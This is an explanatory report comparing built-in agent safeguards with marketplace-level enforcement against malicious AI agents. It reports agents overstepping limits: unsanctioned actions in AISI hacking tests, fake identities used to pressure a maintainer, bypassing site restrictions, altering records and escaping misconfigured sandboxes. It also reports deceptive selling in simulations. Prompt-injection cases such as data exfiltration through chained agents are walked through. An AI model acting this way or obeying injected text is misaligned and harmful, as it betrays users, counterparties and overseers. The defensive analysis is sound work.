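# Protecting AI agents from malicious agents: built-in safeguards versus platform-level enforcement

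## Malicious agents and the three places to stop them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying for goods, to reach a goal someone has set. Unlike a chatbot, it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model receives the result and uses it to plan again. An agent's operator is the person or firm that runs it and can change its settings.

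AI agents run by different operators have begun to meet on platforms, which are shared services where agents find one another, communicate or trade. Some of these agents will cheat, steal or spread attacks. Protection can come from safeguards inside each agent, from rules that the platform applies to everyone, or from courts and regulators. How well each works is partly a technical question. Economists who study crime have long examined how such protections affect one another.

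Trade between agents is new. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a vast economy of agents to emerge without anyone designing it. But when Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, most agents still worked inside one organisation or dealt with customers under tight restrictions. Consumers' own agents had started to use companies' services. Much of the evidence about agents that deal with strangers therefore comes from simulations and small pilots.

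### How an agent turns malicious

A malicious agent is one that harms others because its operator told it to, because its training left it misaligned (pursuing something other than what its developers intended), or because an attacker took it over. "Malicious" here describes the agent's behavior and does not imply a state of mind.

The simplest way to make an agent malicious is to instruct it to do harm. For example, a fraudster could tell an agent to sell phones that he does not own. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) predicts that alignment training will often lead an agent to refuse a user with criminal plans. But users can also jailbreak a model by finding a prompt that gets it to override its training, and a fraudster can try another model if the first one refuses.

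Faulty training can make an agent harmful even when nobody intends harm. If a developer rewards a sales agent for every closed deal, the agent may learn to describe scratched goods as "like new" because that closes deals faster. This is called specification gaming, where a model meets the letter of its goal but not the developer's intent. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, lists it among the security risks of models that no attacker has tampered with.

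Attackers often take over an agent through prompt injection, planting text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction. This works because models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, a point that *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) takes from the programmer Simon Willison. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 injection attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from a single actor. That figure does not measure how many agents obeyed. An injection can also include an instruction to pass it on, so one compromised agent can spread it to every agent it talks to.

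These categories sometimes overlap. NIST also lists poisoned training data and backdoors deliberately hidden in a model, which are attacks carried out through training. For protection, it matters more whether the operator is complicit. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, or a developer has trained it badly, the operator is usually a victim too and has some reason to fix it. An operator who ordered the fraud will not install a safeguard against it, and will remove one that came with the agent.

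### A marketplace for used phones

A buyer on an online marketplace for second-hand electronics might send an agent built by one firm to find a phone for under $250. A seller's agent, built by another firm, offers a phone. A third company owns the marketplace, and none of the three can look inside the others' systems. The seller's agent may be advertising a phone that does not exist, on its operator's orders. It may be describing a scratched phone as new because it learned to sell that way. Or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in a listing for every visiting buyer's agent to send its payment to an outside account.

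Most of this is realistic. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, let agents haggle for a week over the real belongings of 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where diners' agents deal with restaurants' agents, and its experiments expose them to fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection.

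The buyer's first defence is an in-agent safeguard, which the developer or operator places in or around one agent. Hers might include training to ignore instructions that appear in listings, a filter that strips out hidden text, a $250 spending limit, and a sandbox, which is a closed environment that stops the agent's actions from reaching the rest of the machine or network. In platform-level enforcement, the marketplace applies rules to every agent on it. It can check agents, refuse or record their actions, and sanction or remove them. For example, the company could verify who operates each seller, or hold the money until the phone arrives. Outside the marketplace, courts and regulators can make the seller's operator pay damages or a fine, or send him to prison.

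Hyland-Wood and colleagues divide the safeguards slightly differently, into guardrails inside the model, guardrails around a single agent, and guardrails at the "interaction point", where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs the agent controls the first two and can switch them off, and neither gives the other side a record to check, which is a good reason to count them as one place. (Hyland-Wood and colleagues have a stake in the argument, since they designed the interaction-point system that they test.) *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares safeguards in the agent to driver training and the shared systems outside it to traffic lights. Reid and colleagues reserve a separate category for open environments, where agents meet on the public internet and no central authority governs them, which leaves the middle of the three places empty.

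Any of these protections can work by prevention, which makes a harmful act impossible, or by deterrence, which punishes it afterwards. A marketplace uses prevention when it refuses a second sale of the same phone, and deterrence when it suspends the seller after a complaint. A court that awards damages also uses deterrence. Deterrence is harder to apply to AI agents than to people because, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, agents do not fear punishment, may not remember it, and act from a prompt instead of from interests of their own. Threatening the operator is more likely to work, provided that someone can find them.

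### Why a loyal agent can still harm a stranger

The marketplace would need policing even if every developer aligned its agents properly. Buyers and sellers want different things, and serving one of them perfectly does not by itself keep an agent from harming the other.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market much like the one above, in which 100 agents traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then handed 20 of those agents to a model under test and ran the market for seven more days with ordinary instructions, deadline pressure, or instructions to exploit other traders. They repeated this for five models in copies of three markets, for 45 runs in all. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals were completed even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition. Under instructions to exploit, the share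 was 33.4%. Agents that followed those instructions made their owners richer at the buyers' expense, with average weekly earnings per agent rising from $20 to $33. Most of the increase came from goods that the sellers never held.

Nobody had told the agents behind the 15.4% figure to cheat, yet all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, and each did so more often under a deadline. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. Reserving it would have prevented the seller from promising it to a second buyer, whichever model the seller used. The exact percentages come from a simulation with invented traders and may not carry over to a real market, but even without them one would expect an owner's instruction to cheat to cause losses for strangers.

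Loyalty can even require an agent to withhold information. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents that talk to a counterparty on someone's behalf, and counts it as a failure when an agent leaks what its principal (the person it acts for) wanted to keep private. A seller's agent is doing its job when it conceals the lowest price its owner would accept, but the same loyalty would also justify concealing a failing battery. Separating the two cases requires a rule of fair dealing that binds both sides.

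*Project Deal* describes a milder case in which nobody cheated. Anthropic ran parallel versions of its market in which some employees had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed. This may not be a wrong that anyone should punish, since people have always bargained with unequal skill, but the people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage, and people who don't notice a loss won't buy better protection, complain to the platform or go to court.

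Alignment need not mean obedience, because a developer can train a model to be honest with everyone, including its owner's counterparties. Such training would help wherever sellers used it. But a buyer cannot see which model a seller runs or what instructions the seller has given it, and the sellers she most needs protection from are the ones who will look for a model that will deceive her.

Some researchers go further and argue that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, call security "non-compositional" for this reason and give the example of agents colluding through messages that look innocent. They say they are anticipating threats that few people have yet observed in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for the same conclusion but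 concedes that none of the experiments it cites establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The claim about groups of perfectly aligned agents therefore rests mostly on theory. The narrower claim, that an agent's loyalty to its owner does not protect a counterparty, requires only a conflict of interest, which is present in every sale.

### Locks, alarms and police

Long before AI agents existed, economists asked how potential victims and the state should share the work of protection. Private protection is what potential victims pay for to keep themselves safe, such as locks, alarms or in-agent safeguards. Public enforcement is detection and punishment by the state. The private share is large. Cook and MacDonald (2010), in *Public Safety through Private Action*, put the American private security industry's receipts at $40 billion in 2007, compared with $99 billion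 of public spending on police in 2006. They argue that whether private protection serves society depends on how well the private incentive to buy it matches the social costs and benefits. When these don't match, people can buy too much protection or too little.

Home security illustrates three terms: externality, free riding and displacement. An externality is a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. Burglar alarms create one because the public pays for police to answer false alarms. Cook and MacDonald cite figures of 36 million false alarms in the US in 2000, at a public cost of $1.8 billion. Free riding means protecting too little because others bear part of the loss or provide part of the protection, as when a household skips the deadbolt because its neighbours pay for a night patrol. Displacement is the movement of an attack from a protected target to a less protected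 one, as when a burglar sees a new alarm at one house and breaks into the house next door. Free riding leaves a street with too few locks, whereas displacement can lead households to buy too many, because each is paying to move the loss next door.

Two protections are substitutes if more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. An all-night guard makes a second lock nearly worthless, whereas an alarm is worth more the faster the police respond. Records of agents' payments similarly become valuable when somebody has the power to hear a dispute and order a refund. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's payment protocol for agents creates records that can show what information each participant received, but that the protocol does not help a customer whose agent buys something she never approved.

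Crowding out happens when a rise in one party's protection causes a fall in another's. A household might stop locking its back door once the police double their patrols. Private protection can also crowd out public protection. Cook and MacDonald note a worry that affluent people who buy effective private protection will become less willing to support public policing. Crowding out is easy to confuse with substitution, which concerns what a protection is worth rather than how people respond. When that worth changes, people may not respond at all, out of inattention or habit.

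The phrase "private enforcement" has two senses. It can mean potential victims guarding themselves, which is private protection as defined above. It can also mean private parties enforcing the law, by suing a wrongdoer or collecting a bounty for exposing one, a practice with its own economic theory. In the marketplace, the buyer who installs a filter is using private protection. Suing the seller's operator would be private enforcement of the law, which, unlike the filter, depends on a court.

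A platform fits neither side of the economists' division. It resembles a small state in how it treats its members, since it writes rules, investigates complaints and expels offenders. But it is usually a private firm that earns its income from fees, and it may profit from a sale it should have stopped. Cook and MacDonald describe a partial precedent in the business improvement district, a non-profit body that property owners set up to provide local services, including security. It can tax every owner in the area, even those who never signed the petition for it. A marketplace company likewise protects a whole community and recovers the cost from its members, although it answers to its shareholders and its members can leave.

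A platform also lacks the state's power over outsiders. Amazon had obtained a court order that kept Perplexity's AI tool from buying goods on Amazon for its users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool had broken computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The dispute was about an agent that shopped at its users' request, not about fraud. Amazon could decide whom it wanted on its site, but it went to court like any other private litigant to enforce that decision against another company's agent.

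## Safeguards inside the agent

An agent's safeguards form layers around its model, and different parties supply them. The developer trains the model, the firm that builds a product on it adds filters, permission limits and a sandbox, and the user decides which accounts to connect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group, separates probabilistic controls, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which hold whatever the model does. For example, training may lead the phone buyer's agent to ignore a listing's instruction to send $900 to a stranger, while a $250 cap on its payment card stops the payment even if the agent tries to make it.

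### Training and written principles

Developers train models to follow written principles. Some also train them to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from the developer and the user outrank text from a web page or another agent. This training changes what the model tends to do but adds no separate check, so the model itself still has to recognise a bad instruction. The training fails when an attacker finds wording that the model does not recognise as a bad instruction, or when the model breaks its own rules to finish a hard task.

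Developers can often train away a failure once they can measure it. Anthropic reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models used blackmail, but its later case studies describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

Some of the most direct evidence on trained restraint comes from tests in which other safeguards were missing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer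 refused.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

The rate of 10 in 122 cannot be generalized to ordinary shopping or office work, because the task was hacking and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that their targets were real. But some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

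Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases, some from everyday work inside the company. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

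In September, Anthropic had assessed a more serious set of cybersecurity incidents and concluded that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The models had kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. However, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, so confusion about what was real cannot fully explain the behavior.

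Both organisations responded by restricting what agents could reach. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Training had restrained the agents in most of AISI's runs, but neither organisation was willing to rely on it alone once an agent could affect strangers.

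### Marking and filtering what the agent reads

A model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so the agent's developer may try to help it tell the two apart. One technique, spotlighting, labels or encodes untrusted text to show the model where it came from. Another repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. A separate model can also remove suspicious instructions from a listing before the agent reads it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that all three techniques rely on learned behavior and give no hard guarantee. For example, the agent may ignore the label, or the filtering model may miss an instruction.

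Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks in an agent's inputs, its outputs or its model's internal activity. The developer usually runs them, but the firm deploying the agent can add its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

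A classifier can miss an attack or block legitimate work, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic accepted more false alarms from the classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 to get a wider safety margin against jailbreaks. Published results can also overstate how well a defence works. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a finding by Nasr and colleagues that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, got past twelve published defences.

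### Permission limits and sandboxes

Permission limits control which tools an agent can use, which data it can read and how much it can spend. The operator or user sets them, and ordinary software checks each request. Some products let users grant one-time access to sensitive data, or run the agent while logged out of their accounts.

These limits fail when they allow more than the task requires. In the AISI incident, as Bhushan (2026) describes it in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, the agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and this also let them contact strangers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without settling what it is authorised to do there. An agent with permission to pay sellers can pay the wrong seller. Bhushan recommends short-lived credentials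 that grant less access each time one agent or program hands work to another.

An agent can ask a person to approve its riskier steps. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through these requests without reading them, which gives only the appearance of oversight. Approval also becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

The firm deploying the agent normally installs the sandbox, which can fail because of a software flaw or a settings error. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity. A review of Anthropic's internal evaluations found that agents had taken advantage of misconfigured sandboxes, though none compromised an outside system. AISI's sandbox worked as designed, but the design allowed internet access. Many operators never turn on a sandbox.

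Sandboxes have a further weakness when agents trade with each other. A shopping agent has to send messages and money to strangers, so a sandbox that blocked both would also block the purchase.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which permissions an agent should hold together. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

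- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message instructing it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack requires all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

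The phone buyer's agent also has all three properties if it works alone. It reads strangers' listings, holds payment details and spends money. Under the rule, its owner would have to approve the payment, as the user does in Meta's example of a travel assistant. This protects her, but she loses some of the convenience of an agent that shops unattended. Meta allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens private files. That would not help a buyer whose agent has to pay at the end.

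Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information that an injection adds to an answer. Some useful agents, such as those that run in the background, do not fit the rule well, and Meta is researching whether oversight agents could approve actions in place of a human.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

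CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, tries to let an agent keep all three properties. It assumes that injected text will sometimes fool a model and arranges the system so that a fooled model can do little. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. In the phone market they would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads the buyer's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no listings. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language: search the listings, extract each price and seller, pick the cheapest phone under $250, and pay.
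2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan. It passes the text of each listing to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return values such as a price.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value that depends on a listing keeps the listing's tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of policies. One policy might forbid payment to any account number that came from the text of a listing.

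An instruction hidden in a listing reaches only the quarantined model, so it cannot add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number instead of the seller's. The tags and policies are meant to catch this kind of corruption.

CaMeL does not detect lies. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing plan the agent follows. If the plan is to buy any phone described as "like new", a seller can still sell the agent a scratched phone by describing it that way. CaMeL would not have protected the cheated buyers in Wang and colleagues' simulated bazaar.

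The original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. CaMeL solved fewer tasks partly because its privileged model commits to a plan before it sees any data. If a listing shows that the phone needs a separate charger, an ordinary agent can add a search for one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it.

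The seven-point gap does not hold for every model or task. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. When each agent used CaMeL, GPT-5.5's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 86.6% to 73.2%, and the older GPT-4.1's fell from 78.4% to 38.1%. On a separate industrial maintenance benchmark, the five models lost an average of 21.6 points, and the two strongest lost an average of 13.4. Better models seem to write better plans, but the trend is uneven. Claude Fable 5 lost 21 points on the maintenance tasks, while GPT-5.5 lost five.

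### Newer designs

Designs from 2026 mostly extend what CaMeL can protect rather than reduce its overhead. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every step the plan could take, and a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. A rule might require the agent to confirm the seller's identity before it pays. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path and the privileged model revises the plan. This saves the time and expense of starting a plan that would fail halfway. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

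Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more serious gap that appears when CaMeL agents work together. They set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to also send the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled this text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to the outside address.

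The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered GPT-5.5's score on harmless tasks by another seven points.

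Multi-CaMeL works for a hierarchy in which each agent takes orders from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave arrangements between peers, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, to future work.

A different approach moves enforcement into the operating system. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares defences by where they act and argues that defences in the prompt lose control of the agent once an injection has influenced it. Its system, Argus, restricts the agent's actions on the machine and lets the agent continue its task after one is blocked, whereas CaMeL needs the user's confirmation to proceed.

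*INFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence against relying on such controls. It tested agents that work through a command line and found no measurable security gain from either a CaMeL-style control or Progent, a system of programmable permissions. Agents using Progent also completed 64–75% fewer tasks on three of the four models with usable measurements. A version of Meta's Llama model trained against injection did become measurably safer. The researchers adapted only CaMeL's policy check, so their CaMeL result is mainly evidence against partial copies. It still shows that a deterministic control is limited by the rules it enforces, and useful rules may be hard to write for an agent that can run almost any command.

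### How well current models resist injection

Prompt-injection scores mean little without knowing how the models were tested. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attempts succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 benchmark cases against each of their five models. Figures from the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, show how the risk changes with repeated attempts.

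| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, 41 scenarios (Dziemian and colleagues) | 0.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same competition | 8.5% of attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 949 benchmark cases, several agents, no CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 24.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same benchmark | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Same benchmark | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, 200 attempts (VentureBeat) | 0% |
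| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, by the 200th attempt, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same interface, by the 200th attempt, with added safeguards | 57.1% |

Attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro almost three times as often in one test as in the other, so ranking models across tests would be a mistake. GPT-5.5's zero success rate for attackers is encouraging, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that it may reflect the attacks in the benchmark rather than immunity to stronger, adaptive ones. The Opus 4.6 results are especially relevant to a marketplace, where an attacker whose listing fails can post another, so a low success rate per attempt is of limited reassurance unless someone limits the number of attempts.

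Newer models appear more resistant to prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

But the Opus 5.5 card also shows that a model that resists injection may still endanger other people. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Injection resistance protects an agent's owner from instructions hidden by strangers, but it doesn't protect other people from an owner who tells the agent to commit fraud. A model can get better at resisting injection while getting worse at refusing such requests.

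### What the agent knows and what outsiders cannot check

The best argument for in-agent safeguards is that the agent has information the platform lacks. A marketplace may see an ordinary $240 payment to a registered seller without knowing that the buyer asked for an unlocked phone, or that she told her agent to spend no more than $200 on one with a cracked screen. Her agent can check each action against those instructions. She also doesn't have to reveal her limits to a platform that might profit from knowing them.

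These safeguards also work wherever the agent goes. The same filter and spending cap apply in a marketplace, an email inbox or a part of the open web that no platform governs. Meta's spam attack, for example, arrives by email, where a marketplace's rules wouldn't apply. An operator can also install safeguards today, without waiting for competitors, platforms or legislators to agree. This makes the agent a natural place to start guarding against hijacking and honest mistakes, since the operator could lose from both.

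The same independence is a weakness when the operator is the threat. AISI could switch off the classifiers because it had a legitimate arrangement with the developers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos is available only to organisations that apply. Vetting makes sense here, but the arrangement also shows that such safeguards can be separate from the model's abilities, so a fraudster may be able to run a capable agent without them.

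A buyer cannot tell whether a seller's agent runs the safeguards the seller claims. Hyland-Wood and colleagues give the example of safeagents, a program that sits between an agent and its model, blocks unsafe tool calls and records them in a file on the operator's side. A seller could claim to run such a program, and the buyer would see the same messages whether or not the claim was true.

CaMeL's tags also have this problem. They are reliable within one system because its interpreter applies them, but a dishonest seller could label hostile text as a trusted instruction before sending it. The buyer's agent can protect itself by treating everything from the seller as untrusted data. It still cannot make the seller's agent honest or verify that the phone exists unless the platform where they meet enforces a rule on both agents.

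## Enforcement by the platform

The marketplace in the phone example can require things of a seller's agent that a buyer cannot. Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for the technical systems and shared protocols, outside any single agent, that make this possible. Some of this infrastructure is for attributing actions to particular agents and the people behind them, some for shaping how agents interact, and some for detecting and repairing harm.

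One argument for infrastructure is that developers struggle to make agents themselves robust against attack, so a company that deals with other people's agents may need some assurance that does not depend on how those agents were trained. Infrastructure could also give developers a commercial reason to add safeguards. Browsers warn users about sites that lack a secure connection, and a certification system could similarly warn agents away from counterparties that lack certain safeguards.

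Many parts of Chan and colleagues' 2025 research agenda were only proposals. By late 2026, platforms can build some of the steps from working systems, but others barely exist. Suppose a seller's agent comes to the marketplace to sell a phone for $240.

### Tying the agent to an accountable party

The marketplace first needs to know whose agent this is. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the seller's name and release it only when a buyer has a claim against the seller.

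A separate agent ID identifies the particular running copy of the agent. One model can serve thousands of users, so the marketplace can't identify a copy from the model's name alone. An agent can also create sub-agents and split a harmful task among them, and an ID could link their activity back to the original agent.

Many owners give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, since a service may be unable to distinguish the owner's actions from the agent's. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. Companies can do much of this for their own agents with existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets an account holder give a program limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE issues identities to software running on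 a company's systems. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry proposal, would give every agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims.

Short credential lifetimes help because many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies the seller's token from a log file can trade as the seller until the token expires. A technique called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession makes the copy much less useful by also requiring a secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens.

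Enforcement is more complicated when agents delegate work. The seller's agent might hire a second agent to write the listing and a third to arrange shipping. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, draws on work by Marc Stiegler to list seven features of sharing access in the physical world that online systems don't fully support. They include passing on only part of a permission, revoking it later, naming who is responsible for each delegation, and delegating across organisations. The marketplace would need all four to let the shipping agent see the buyer's address without also letting it change the price.

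A public market is harder to police than a company's own network. NIST notes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of a consumer's agent and may struggle to tell it from a human, especially if the owner has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online authentication, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would bind an agent to its user. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST was still asking how organisations might identify the agents on their own systems. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). But the project is not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, as Hogan Lovells notes in *Shaping the future of AI security*, and the marketplace has to treat every new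 seller's agent as untrusted.

According to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026), there was no single ratified standard for agent identity by mid-2026. Until there is one, a marketplace's most practical option is to verify the person or company that opens an account and hold them responsible for what the account does, much as ride-hailing companies verify drivers. The buyer then has someone to pursue if the operator is a fraudster. This helps less when an attacker has hijacked an honest seller's agent, because the records identify the seller rather than the attacker.

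Identity checks can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose users to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked IDs could help attackers find valuable targets. They conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. It is easier to justify for an agent that handles a stranger's payment details than for one that posts in a forum.

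### Admitting agents and their add-ons

A verified owner can still run a badly secured agent. The marketplace could therefore ask for a certificate, perhaps from an auditor, stating which tools the agent can use, how much human oversight it has or how it handles private data. But Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet certify that an agent will never break a given safety rule, and a certificate that promised this would give false assurance.

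Certifiers can also be careless. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. As an example of adverse selection, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Dishonest sellers may similarly be the most eager to get a badge if the certifier asks few questions.

Platforms also need to screen the add-ons that users install on their agents. These add-ons, often called skills, contain instructions and code, and anyone may be able to upload them to a shared registry. One malicious skill can compromise every agent that installs it. This became a practical problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call OpenClaw and its derivatives the fastest-growing open-source project in history. In February 2026, OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub,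 began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and it blocks downloads of those flagged as malicious. Malware scanners are better at recognising hostile code than hostile instructions in ordinary English, so a skill that tells the agent to send its owner's files to an attacker may get through.

The marketplace might also give agents their own interface, separate from the website that people use, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If an injection started copying itself from agent to agent, the company could close the channel while human customers kept shopping. Two widely used protocols could support such a channel: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. However, neither stops an agent from using the ordinary website and passing as a person. CAPTCHAs don't reliably catch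 this, so Chan and colleagues suggest making the agent channel faster and less restricted than the website.

### Checking, refusing and recording an action

Once admitted, the agent accepts an offer of $240. Before the acceptance takes effect, the marketplace can check it, including whether the agent has permission to make it. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can describe a permission narrowly, such as a single payment of up to $250 to a named seller. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation (2026), gives services a standard way to ask a separate policy system whether to allow a request. The Foundation says the identity and access systems that agents depend on are still maturing.

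Permission checks would not have stopped the double sales in Wang and colleagues' simulated bazaar, because the sellers had permission to sell. The marketplace also needs rules about the state of the market, such as reserving the phone once the agent accepts an offer.

Holding the buyer's money in escrow works on the same principle. Chan and colleagues classify escrow as a commitment device, a mechanism that enforces what the parties have agreed. Software can run escrow automatically if the deciding fact is available in digital form, such as a courier's delivery scan, but not if it depends on something like whether the item's screen is cracked.

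If the marketplace allows an action, it can record the action in a signed entry. The digital signature proves which key signed the entry and shows whether anyone has altered it since. It does not show that the content is true or safe, and an honest agent can sign a message that an attacker planted. But signatures can help when the platform combines them with other checks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an experiment with six agents in which defences at the boundaries between agents, including signing messages and cleaning incoming text, cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%.

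### Reporting, proving and sanctioning

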